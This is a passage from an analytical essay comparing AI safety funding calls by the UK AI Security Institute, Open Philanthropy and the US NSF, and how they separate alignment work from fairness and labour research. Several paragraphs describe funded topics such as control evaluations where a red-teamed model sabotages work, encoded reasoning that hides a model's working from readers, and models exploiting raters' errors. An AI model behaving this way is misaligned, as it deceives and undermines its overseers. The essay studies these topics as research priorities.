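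Twelve projects concern workers, institutions, information or privacy, whereas most of the Alignment Project awards with detailed descriptions fund research on models. Macrae's plan for investigating and learning from incidents is close to what Dobbe recommended. The later argument over who should investigate the Hugging Face incident suggests that such a procedure would be useful.

Under protecting workers, AISI listed studies of how automation affects operators' skills, risk training for union workers, and research on AI adoption in local government. The union training appears to belong to Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London. Her title presents workers as people who can counter systemic risks, so the research treats them as a source of safety as well as possible victims. After such training, a union representative who knows that overworked staff approve drafts unread could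 warn management about errors and also argue for more staff. The title does not show whether bargaining is part of the project.

The words bias, discrimination and fairness do not appear in any of the 20 titles or in the seven focus areas in AISI's summary. Researchers may study unequal treatment within a broader project, most obviously Sheil's, which aims at "ethically informed" safety, or Keers's, which is about courts. Market structure and the power of AI companies are also missing from the titles. AISI had raised these subjects in the call, but none appears as the main subject of an award. AISI did not publish the titles of unsuccessful proposals, so the gap may simply reflect who applied.

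The four projects on AI agents address Großmann's worry about groups of well-behaved systems. AISI said some of this work would explore whether competition or collusion can emerge "without designer intent". For instance, two shops might each tell an agent to maximise profit. If each agent learns that cutting prices provokes the other to do the same, both may settle on high prices without communicating. Neither shop intended this, and a test of either agent alone might find nothing wrong. The Alignment Project later funded Zhijing Jin's research on groups of agents, so the two funds overlap here.

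The Oxford project by Hawes, a roboticist, and Chang, a philosopher, crosses the boundary more clearly. Chang is known for the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not equally good. A system that gives each option a single score cannot represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. AISI described the project's aim as improving AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices". By AISI's definitions, that is closer to model safety than to systemic safety.

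### From safety to security

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

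In the letter, Kyle also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination. He kept one concern of alignment researchers within the remit, telling Onwurah that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves.

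Ministers denied that much had changed. Kyle told the UK Parliament in a statement that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. But The Independent noted that when Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he promised research on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Officials wrote in AISI's May 2024 guidance that models had been the focus, which supports Kyle's account of the institute's emphasis. But he was wrong about its formal remit, which had included bias from the beginning, and AISI had invited proposals on biased public services only four months before his statement.

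Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told LBC he was "deeply concerned" that any attention to bias had been explicitly cut from the AI Safety Institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the rebranding disappointing because attention was shifting from bias and transparency to crime and national security.

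The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focuses on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It presents the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and argues that such systems can themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. This objection concerns how the state uses AI, so putting bias back into the institute's remit would not have answered it. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced an agreement with Anthropic on the economic opportunities of AI. A critic of institutional power might point out that the government narrowed the institute's remit and signed a deal with a developer on the same day, but nothing suggests that one caused the other.

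The renaming probably had little effect on the 20 grants. AISI had planned to make its final decisions by mid-January and to start the projects on 5 February, nine days before Kyle's speech. The announcement of the winners uses the new name, so it came after the renaming, but it still includes work on misinformation, privacy and employment. The policy Kyle announced is therefore not a safe explanation for the lack of a project on fairness.

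Kyle's defence relied on a division of work within one department, and that arrangement may have ended. GOV.UK now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, although the institute's home page still calls it a directorate of the science department. If GOV.UK is up to date, the institute and the bias programmes Kyle cited may answer to different ministers.

### The sums, and the missing second phase

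After the renaming, AISI opened two larger funds.

| Fund | Opened | Sum | Size of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | October 2024 | £4 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | About £450,000 on average |

The Challenge Fund concentrates on security, including cyberattacks and misuse. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that it also covers protecting critical systems from failure. Some of the systemic programme's topics therefore continued under the new fund. The UK AI Security Institute did not mention jobs or unequal treatment when it described the fund, though it welcomed other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

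The Alignment Project's £27 million is nearly seven times the budget of the systemic programme's first phase and about three times the programme's full £8.5 million. These ratios are an imperfect measure of the government's priorities, because the £27 million includes contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, whereas the UK government announced the systemic fund as government money. Research that trains and tests models also needs expensive computing, so equal budgets would not buy equal amounts of research.

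The outside contributions may still reflect corporate incentives. A company that builds models can use a better alignment method in its products. It has less to gain from a study of what happens when ten banks depend on one supplier, especially if the company is that supplier. A fund that grows by attracting corporate partners is therefore likely to grow faster if it supports research on models than if it supports research on systemic risks, even if officials consider both equally important. This is a conjecture, since the government has not said whether it sought partners for the systemic programme.

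AISI had promised that the first phase would lead to something larger. It described the 20 grants as exploratory and said it would judge their success partly by whether they identified promising directions for "larger grants in Phase 2". With £4 million committed, £4.5 million remained.

No official page in the programme's record shows that the second phase opened. When AISI announced the winners, it mentioned the coming 12 months of research but not another round. On a version of its grants page that advertised a webinar for June 2025, the institute says that the 20 projects are under way and the application window is closed, and it describes the programme's aims in the past tense.

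Two commercial sites give more hopeful accounts, which contradict each other. Werner (2024) wrote in an update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, dated September 2025, that the science department had confirmed in July a second phase of £4 million to £4.5 million, with a call in October and decisions by early 2026. Cummings (2026) wrote in March, in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, that larger rounds were still to come.

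Neither account is reliable enough to settle whether the second phase took place. Werner's update credits the first round with work on elections, energy and "systemic red teaming", none of which appears in the 20 titles. His figure for the second phase also matches what was left of the original budget, so it could be a guess based on the 2024 announcement. Cummings presented the awards as news about a year after the projects were due to start, and may have taken the reference to future rounds from the same announcement. The safest conclusion is that the government promised a second phase, but there is no official confirmation that it happened.

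The government has since funded related subjects by other routes. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) mentions a new AI Economics Institute, which will study AI's economic effects and could take over some of the questions about jobs. In October 2026 the government also planned a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article mentions AISI's testing of powerful models but does not say whether any of the money will go to systemic research.

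### Studies that fall between the calls

The systemic programme shows that AISI recognised problems outside the model, so the simplest version of the objection is wrong. Whether a separate call is enough depends on what happens to research that doesn't fit wholly within either call. The table below applies the wording of both calls to six possible studies from the invented cases, though reviewers might have decided some of them differently.

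| Study | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| How overworked advisers check an assistant's drafts | Probably out | In |
| Why employers use AI to replace staff or to support them | Out | In |
| Whether piece rates distort the ratings used in training | In | Probably out |
| What annotators earn and whether they can negotiate | Out | Probably out |
| Whether an assistant makes more mistakes for people writing in a second language | Probably out | In |
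| Retraining the assistant to close that gap | Probably out | Out |

The first three rows show separate calls working as intended. Each study clearly fits one call, whose reviewers are likely to understand it, and a study of employers does not have to compete with a cryptography proof on relevance to misaligned systems.

The last two rows are more troubling. Unequal error rates can come from ordinary mistakes, which probably fall outside the Alignment Project. The systemic programme would pay a researcher to find the gap and design an appeals process for it. But if she found that a modest change to the training data would remove most of the gap, making that change would be out of scope. She would need to persuade a third funder, perhaps the Fairness Innovation Challenge, to continue a project that someone else had begun. In the meantime, the council might spend money helping people appeal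 against mistakes that the supplier could have prevented.

Critics of the division between technical and social research can fairly cite this case. They asked for the two to be studied together, and AISI responded with a programme that it defined partly by excluding work on models. AISI could have kept both calls and addressed the criticism by letting systemic projects include work on a model where the research required it. The grant to Hawes and Chang suggests that the people choosing the projects were already willing to be flexible, but applicants relying on the published rule would have had no reason to expect that.

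A separate programme is also easier to end. If AISI had included questions about jobs and unequal treatment in the Alignment Project, research on them could have competed for the £27 million, and removing them would have meant rewriting the call. Because they were in a separate programme, the government only had to leave its second phase unopened to stop funding them through AISI.

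## Open Philanthropy's calls and the defence of specialised funding

Like the UK government, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divides AI research by subject. It has issued separate calls on technical safety, on governance and, since June 2026, on what AI will mean for the world's poor. According to Transformer, it is the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment work, so its choices affect many researchers. Its documents also contain much of the usual defence of narrow calls, which is that a funder does the most good by specialising in problems that others neglect.

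### A call about models with the wrong goals

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. In all of 2024, Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to an analysis by Transformer, a publication it also funds.

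Open Philanthropy chose its research areas with two dangers in mind. The first was that, within a few years, AI agents might do most office work and gain influence in business, government or the armed forces while pursuing goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. The second was that later systems might surpass human ability and outwit the people overseeing them. The funder called this kind of misalignment speculative but thought researchers could already study it by inducing it in the laboratory. It acknowledged "a number of risks" from advanced AI and said this one especially interested it, which leaves open how serious it considered the others.

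Open Philanthropy most clearly excluded ordinary mistakes. One of its favourite areas was the search for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. In its guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) said that proposals there should focus on models that competently pursue an undesirable goal, not on models that hallucinate, misunderstand or get sidetracked. It expected incompetent failures "to resolve over time" as developers made models more capable. Under this rule, the 600 wrong drafts a year from the invented council's assistant are out of scope, but an assistant that had learned to mislead residents to earn better ratings might qualify.

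The prediction is plausible for average error rates, because developers profit from accuracy, but it is less reassuring about fairness. Suppose a better model halves every error rate, so that people writing in a second language get wrong advice 4% of the time instead of 8%, and everyone else 1% instead of 2%. The first group still gets wrong advice four times as often as everyone else. Developers also have less reason to fix mistakes that affect few paying customers.

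In the same area, Open Philanthropy preferred research on behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid, rather than "edge cases in which it's genuinely unclear how the model ought to behave". This suits its purpose, since a model that breaks an explicit rule is good evidence that training failed. But disagreements about values, such as the one over care for an elderly parent, are edge cases of this kind. The preference was not a condition, and it applied to one of the 21 areas.

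Some of the research the call sought went beyond the model itself. Control evaluations, which the call also favoured, test whether people could safely use an AI system even if it were trying to sabotage them. A "blue team" designs safeguards around a model that is doing useful work, and a "red team" controls the model and tries to cause harm before the safeguards stop it. The safeguards can include people, and Open Philanthropy suggested a project on how well human auditing works.

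The council's advisers could take part in such a study. The red team would make the assistant insert false statements about benefits into its drafts, and researchers would count how many the advisers caught under light and heavy workloads. A council could use the results to decide how many advisers it needs. But the study would qualify only because the errors were sabotage. Unintentional mistakes may look different, so advisers might find them easier or harder to spot.

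### Annotators and bias as test material

Annotators appear in Open Philanthropy's documents as an expense and a source of error. Grants could pay for computing, access to models and "companies that generate human data". Open Philanthropy also wanted research on how models exploit the mistakes of the people who rate them, citing a study in which raters missed many errors in text written by a model, including some the researchers considered critical.

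The suggested projects in this area involve larger models, more realistic feedback and better ways to correct raters, but not the raters' pay or hours. The funder preferred projects that showed models learning to exploit raters' mistakes, so a study of piece rates could still have fitted if it did more than measure those mistakes. For example, a researcher could train one model on ratings from each pay scheme and check which model gave more confident wrong answers.

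In another area the funder favours, researchers use knowledge of a model's internal workings for a practical aim, and must compare their method with the best methods that do not use such knowledge. Bias appears here as a way to test a technique. One of the funder's examples is an attempt to reduce bias by adjusting a model's internal features, which worked no better than well-chosen prompts.

This offers a possible way to fund a study that probably neither AISI call would have funded, on retraining the assistant so that it no longer makes more mistakes for people who write in a second language. An applicant could propose to find what inside the model causes the gap, correct it, and compare the result with ordinary retraining. But Open Philanthropy would be paying to learn whether the technique works. If ordinary retraining closed the gap more cheaply, residents would benefit, but the finding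 would give Open Philanthropy no reason to fund more work on the gap.

### An open door and familiar judges

The formal entry requirements were light. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It told applicants not to set a high bar for sending the first 300 words, partly because it wanted to gauge demand. It offered to pay for anything from computing credits to a new university laboratory.

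A critic who wanted to question the framework itself would have had a harder time getting funded. The closest fit was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, where Open Philanthropy welcomed critiques of existing research programmes and listed several as good examples. But it wanted writers who were "highly familiar with the discourse around AI risk". It also set a high bar for the whole area, because the subject had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified and because, it wrote, "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

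That is a candid and sensible reason to be cautious with a donor's money, but it also supports the critics' complaint about authority. The funder could address that complaint by hiring or consulting different evaluators.

Outsiders can have some influence when staff write a call. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a placement with the funder's technical safety team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Fellows investigate grants, process proposals and may draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, which usually means reviewing the literature and talking to many people outside the organisation. Their choice of people matters a great deal, because a fellow who asked only machine-learning researchers about human feedback would be unlikely to propose a question about annotators' wages.

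### Governance, and a call about the global poor

Open Philanthropy directed policy and advocacy proposals to its AI governance call. According to the summary in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, the call covered technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law and strategic analysis. Its criteria included track record, cost-effectiveness and a theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to the intended result).

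Applicants could therefore propose work on institutional power, such as studies of how companies decide whether to release a model or what the law should require of them. But the funder wanted work aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A study of how employers use AI to weaken their staff's bargaining position would probably not have qualified, even though it concerns power more directly than much of the eligible work.

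The governance call closed on 25 January 2026. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed, said it expected its giving on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. This may be a better way to fill gaps the staff can see. It is less helpful to outsiders, who could use an open call to propose work on a gap the staff had missed, even if they knew no one at the funder.

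The funder also tries to bring more people into the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (March 2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving programme to help newcomers start work on the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. The funder has also joined the US National Science Foundation in a separate safety call.

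Coefficient Giving's next call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, was much closer to the critics' concerns. It opened in June 2026 with a particular focus on risks and benefits for the global poor. The funder admitted that the vast majority of its work on health and economic growth did not consider the possibility of transformative AI, and described the call as a step towards filling that gap. Deena Mousa, the programme officer who announced the call, wrote that global health donors had generally assumed the future would be fairly continuous with the past.

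Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists a budget of $10 million to $30 million and an application deadline of 21 August. That budget is a quarter to three-quarters of what the funder planned to spend through the technical call. The university adds that the money was not for new AI tools, models or applications aimed at particular health outcomes.

The unit of analysis here is a health system or an economy. Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) lists three examples:

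- research on how global health donors should respond to advances in AI
- technical help to make emerging economies more resilient when AI disrupts their labour markets
- clinical trial and regulatory systems in poorer countries, built before AI-enabled treatments outpace the institutions meant to deliver them

The second example counts against the claim that this funder ignores labour. Fairness is also in scope, at least between rich and poor countries.

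Even the interview study of annotators, which fitted neither AISI call, might have had a chance of funding. Many annotators live in the Global South, and Mousa wanted projects that would measurably improve people's health and economic outcomes. A reviewer might still have asked how annotators' current wages relate to a world transformed by AI. Some alignment researchers are already trying to replace annotators with models, so the researcher could have answered by studying what happens to annotators' incomes when developers do this.

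This call is good evidence of the funder's priorities in 2026, but it did not exist when researchers applied to the technical call in 2025. Open Philanthropy suggested six outside programmes to those applicants, including AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants. AISI had planned to start its 20 systemic projects in February, more than two months before Open Philanthropy's deadline of 15 April. A researcher who followed the suggestion would probably have found applications closed.

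### The case for specialising

Many philanthropists weigh a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). MATS says that fellows with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team write assessments of projects based on these three criteria.

In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy applied all three tests, importance, neglectedness and tractability, to encoded reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for bad behaviour. In encoded reasoning, a model hides part of its working in that text, for instance by storing an intermediate result in the choice between "Sure" and "Alright". The funder limited one research area to this problem because most researchers had neglected it, and because it seemed both riskier and easier to mitigate than other forms of misleading reasoning. But Open Philanthropy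 was comparing encoded reasoning with other faults in models' explanations, so the comparison does not show whether it matters more than discrimination or low pay.

Open Philanthropy did not argue in its call that present harms matter less or that other donors should fund work on them, so defenders of specialisation have to supply those arguments themselves. They can point out that governments enforce laws against discrimination, that foundations such as those in the Humanity AI coalition fund public-interest work on AI, and that almost nobody funded research on deceptive models until a few donors did. They can add that a funder with expert evaluators will choose better projects in one field than in five.

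Engineers sometimes also argue that calls for justice or inclusivity can be hard to turn into specific changes to a model or its training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this the scoping argument. It explains why an engineer might struggle to evaluate a fairness proposal, but not why a funder with $40 million could not find someone able to do so.

Critics also deny that specialists produce the best safety research. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argues that interdisciplinary teams developed almost all of the most effective AI safety tools, including auditing tools and the "red-teaming" of models, in which testers attack them to find weaknesses. If so, Open Philanthropy's first group of research areas, which relies on red teams, uses a method developed by the kind of mixed team that a specialised call makes less likely. Still,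 a few successful tools do not show that mixed teams are better at every task. For example, a sociologist may have little to add to a method for estimating how often a model produces a very rare output.

### How definitions change the totals

Claims of neglect are about money and effort, so people can in principle check them. Technical alignment has certainly become less neglected. Besides Open Philanthropy's $40 million, the Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million, and Transformer reports that ARIA, a UK government research agency, committed £59 million (about $79 million) to its Safeguarded AI programme. Each of these sums is at least three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, although some of the money covers several years. This supports Ahmed's view that funders can no longer take the neglect of AI safety for granted.

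It does not show that fairness or labour is more neglected. That would require a total for each field, and Open Philanthropy gave no figure in its call for what others spend on fairness or labour. Any such total would also depend on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety, even though grantmakers fund it as a field. Ethics spending is no easier to count, because a foundation may record a grant on AI in schools as education, and Coefficient Giving's latest call could count as global health, AI safety or AI ethics.

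An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that misalignment and fairness are equally important and equally tractable, and that each doubling of spending on a problem buys the same amount of progress. Then:

value of an extra pound ∝ importance × tractability ÷ money already spent

If donors spend £50 million on misalignment and £200 million on fairness, an extra pound achieves four times as much if spent on misalignment. But perhaps £170 million of the fairness money pays for companies' checks that they comply with discrimination law, and only £30 million pays for research. An extra pound then achieves about 1.7 times as much in fairness research as in misalignment. Or perhaps someone counts research on how models perform on noisy data as safety research, which raises the safety total from £50 million to £300 million and makes even fairness as a whole look more neglected than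 safety.

All three answers describe the same spending, so a funder that relies on neglectedness has to say what it counted and count both sides at the same level of detail. It is easy to compare one's own narrow problem with someone else's broad field, which makes almost any narrow problem look neglected. Critics can make the same mistake by comparing research on annotators' wages with all of AI safety.

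### Who writes papers with whom

Specialisation also has a drawback if it keeps apart people who could learn from each other. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured that separation in *Mind the Gap!*. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

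The keywords also determined each paper's label:

| Label | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety keywords only | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Ethics keywords only | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Both | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out people with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. To test whether the network's shape could explain this separation, they shuffled the field labels at random many times. The separation was much greater than chance would produce.

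The headline figure needs care, because just over half of the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword. The three percentages fit together only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, for example, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

277 ÷ (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%

214 ÷ (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%

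(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The calculation has no category for mixed authors, so it must either leave them out or assign each of them to one side. Either way, the 83.1% hides a large middle group. Random pairing between two sides of similar size would give about 50%, so the separation is still large. But these figures also fit Bristow and colleagues' objection that the picture of two opposed camps is a caricature.

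The labels could also make the middle group look larger than it is. "Testing" was a safety keyword and "racial bias" an ethics keyword, so a paper on testing hiring software for racial bias could count as mixed even if no safety researcher was involved.

Other results are weaker than they appear. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that communication between the fields depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking safety to ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from a general feature of research networks, in which a few people co-author papers with many others.

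They also counted the pairs of researchers linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Of the pairs with one person from each field, 16.9% were linked, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked this closely to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the fields may therefore reflect how scattered ethics research is.

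### A broader field than its reputation

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked whether safety research is as preoccupied with human extinction as its critics and some of its supporters suggest. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening them all.

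They sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a classifier unreliable. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, included arguments about existential risk and agents that rewrite themselves. Research on goals that conflict with human preferences mostly fell into another group, so the smallest group does not represent all alignment research.

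In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argues that equating AI safety with preventing extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems, and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme cases. She does not want researchers to ignore unlikely catastrophes. Her argument counts against funders who treat misaligned goals as the whole of AI safety, but Open Philanthropy did not do this.

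The review supports the sociotechnical critics less than its title suggests. Most of the variety it found is within engineering, and none of its eight risk groups is about unequal treatment, labour or corporate power. The largest category of methods was new algorithms with experimental tests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" needs more research.

The review's method also affected its result. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning research. The reviewers acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also excluded papers that applied only to one setting and offered no wider lessons. That rule would remove many studies of a single court, hospital or council, so the review cannot show how much such research exists.

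The two studies are compatible because a field can cover many technical problems and still have little contact with fairness researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and interpretability as safety topics.

### Whether funding calls cause the divide

Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate funding streams, conferences and university departments help to sustain the gap, but neither they nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had data on funding. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023, before any of the AISI and Open Philanthropy calls examined so far. Most of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied also came out too early for those calls to have influenced them. Older grants may have had an effect, but a list of co-authors would not show it.

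Causation could also run the other way. Open Philanthropy's evaluators chose topics they already knew, and the researchers they knew probably worked mostly with one another. A narrow call may then reflect an existing division and prolong it. Researchers also choose co-authors for reasons largely unrelated to funders. Someone who trained in computer science may never meet a labour sociologist, and the two fields reward different kinds of publication.

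Funders do not always keep to one field either. A programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also backs technical alignment research through the Alignment Project, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the review, which argues that alignment researchers should think more broadly.

A funder could test whether its calls affect who works together. AISI reserved the right to choose some of its systemic projects by lottery. If a funder used a lottery to choose among teams that combined technical and social researchers, it could compare the winners with the losers a few years later. If the winners had written more papers with coauthors from both groups, the funding would be the most likely reason, because chance alone had decided who received it.

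## The US National Science Foundation's separate calls for fairness and safety

Specialised funders rely on others to pay for the work they leave out, and for several years the US National Science Foundation (NSF) seemed to be funding that work. The NSF provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at American academic institutions. It opened a call on fairness in AI in 2019, one on safety in 2023, and one on responsible technology in 2024. Private partners helped to pay for all three.

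### Three calls from one agency

The table compares the first versions of three NSF calls: the fairness call (NSF, 2019), *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), and *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024).

| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | ReDDDoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned sum | $7.6 million | $20 million over two years | $16 million |
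| Partners | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Five philanthropic funders, including the Ford Foundation |
| Problem | People will not widely accept AI unless it is trustworthy and fair | Ordinary tests give little assurance about conditions a system has never met | Ethical concerns and community values need a place at every stage of a technology's life |
| Unit of analysis | Algorithms and the systems that use them | A whole system with machine learning inside it | The process of designing and deploying a technology |
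| Required evidence | Measures of progress and a plan for work in real systems | A precise safety claim, its assumptions and a validation plan | A suitable team and a plan for involving the people concerned |

NSF planned about the same level of funding for its fairness and safety programmes. ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* reports that the agency and the company each planned to commit up to $10 million over three years, so the fairness programme could have matched the safety programme's $20 million. The funding gap between the UK's alignment and systemic calls was much larger.

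NSF justified the fairness programme largely by the need for public acceptance, which would help the country "further capitalize on the potential of AI technologies". Acceptance is an odd test of fairness, because people may accept an unfair system if they don't know how it treats them. Justifying fairness this way also leaves little room for Jenna Burrell's question of whether to use AI at all.

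The programme was narrower than its name. NSF funded computational research, expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, and required every project to show computational innovation. These conditions would have made it hard for a sociologist to lead a team, though one could join as a member.

One of the suggested topics was proof that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to miss a hearing. In each of two groups of 100 people, it flags 80% of those who would miss the hearing and 20% of those who would attend. If 50 people in the first group would miss it, the software flags 40 of them and 10 others, so a flag is right 80% of the time. If only 20 in the second group would miss it, the software flags 16 of them and 16 others, so a flag is right half the time. Unless the groups miss hearings equally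 often or the software makes no mistakes, the court has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. NSF's topics did not include who should make that choice.

NSF required proposals to include a section on pilots, tests or deployments in real systems, and returned those without one unreviewed. According to the CCC Blog, NSF announced the first ten recipients in March 2020. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) describes a second round with projects on hiring, medicine, education, criminal justice and human services. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness* describes 13 more projects, including work to make speech recognition more accessible.

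ReDDDoT came closest to a sociotechnical approach. NSF wanted teams that combined fields such as computing, sociology, economics and law, and it accepted applications from community organisations and tribal nations. One goal was to empower "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" to take part from the earliest stages of design. NSF also suggested research on how communities could govern a changing technology, which is a question of institutional power. Labour was less prominent in the call, which had workforce goals for training scientists and engineers but did not mention annotators. AI was only one of three priority areas, alongside biotechnology and disaster prevention. NSF eventually awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams.

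### Whole systems with few people in them

The safety call complicates the claim that alignment funders locate the problem in the model. NSF defined a learning-enabled system as a system with embedded machine learning components, and gave examples from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles. Applicants had to explain in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for their system, identify the assumptions about its surroundings that this safety depended on, and show how they would test the result. Applicants for the larger grants also had to experiment on an actual system.

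This partly avoids the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described. Under NSF's rules, an applicant making a safety claim about court software would arguably have had to state what the claim assumed about the judges.

NSF's idea of safety was also broader than the one in Open Philanthropy's own 2025 call, where Open Philanthropy steered applicants in one area away from incompetent failures. In its 2023 call, which Open Philanthropy co-funded, NSF counted prediction errors and system crashes as unsafe, as well as "competently achieving unintended objectives". But it ruled out research on securing systems against attackers, and projects that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks.

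The call discusses deployment throughout, asking for methods to monitor systems in use and to reason about their safety in unpredictable environments, but it says less about people. The programme description refers to the developers and practitioners who would apply the research, and it lists "reliability under human error" as one possible meaning of safety. It does not mention users or the patients and defendants whom a system might harm, nor does it discuss unequal treatment. When NSF announced the first awards, it said that they would help AI advance "hand in hand with user safety", but it had not asked applicants to consult any users.

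NSF also judges every proposal on its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. NSF's examples include improving individual well-being and increasing the participation of women, disabled people and other underrepresented groups in science. A safety researcher could therefore gain credit for recruiting a more diverse team without checking whether their system worked equally well for everyone.

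Consider a hospital system that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. It detects 98% of emergencies, and nurses respond to 95% of its alarms in time:

share of emergencies with a timely response = share detected × share of alarms answered in time = 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%

Testing the model alone would produce only the 98% figure. An end-to-end claim also has to include how often nurses respond in time, which gives the hospital an assumption to check. If staff cuts reduced timely responses to 70% of alarms, the overall figure would fall to 69%, and the hospital would know the original claim no longer held.

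Suppose that the system's sensor works less well on dark skin. It detects 99.5% of emergencies among the 90% of patients with lighter skin, but only 84.5% among the 10% with darker skin. Overall it still detects 98%, and with the original staffing 93% of emergencies still get a timely response, but that figure is about 95% for patients with lighter skin and 80% for those with darker skin. An applicant could meet a 93% target without reporting this gap. NSF let applicants set a target for each group but didn't require it.

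The first awards went mainly to engineering. ExecutiveGov reports that 11 projects shared $10.9 million, and its examples include safety-aware machine learning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a University of Pennsylvania project that connects the design of a system before use with its adaptation during use. The project studies a system in its setting, but that setting is mostly a physical environment, while the critics' deployment context also includes an employer who decides how many nurses to hire.

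### What private partners could see and decide

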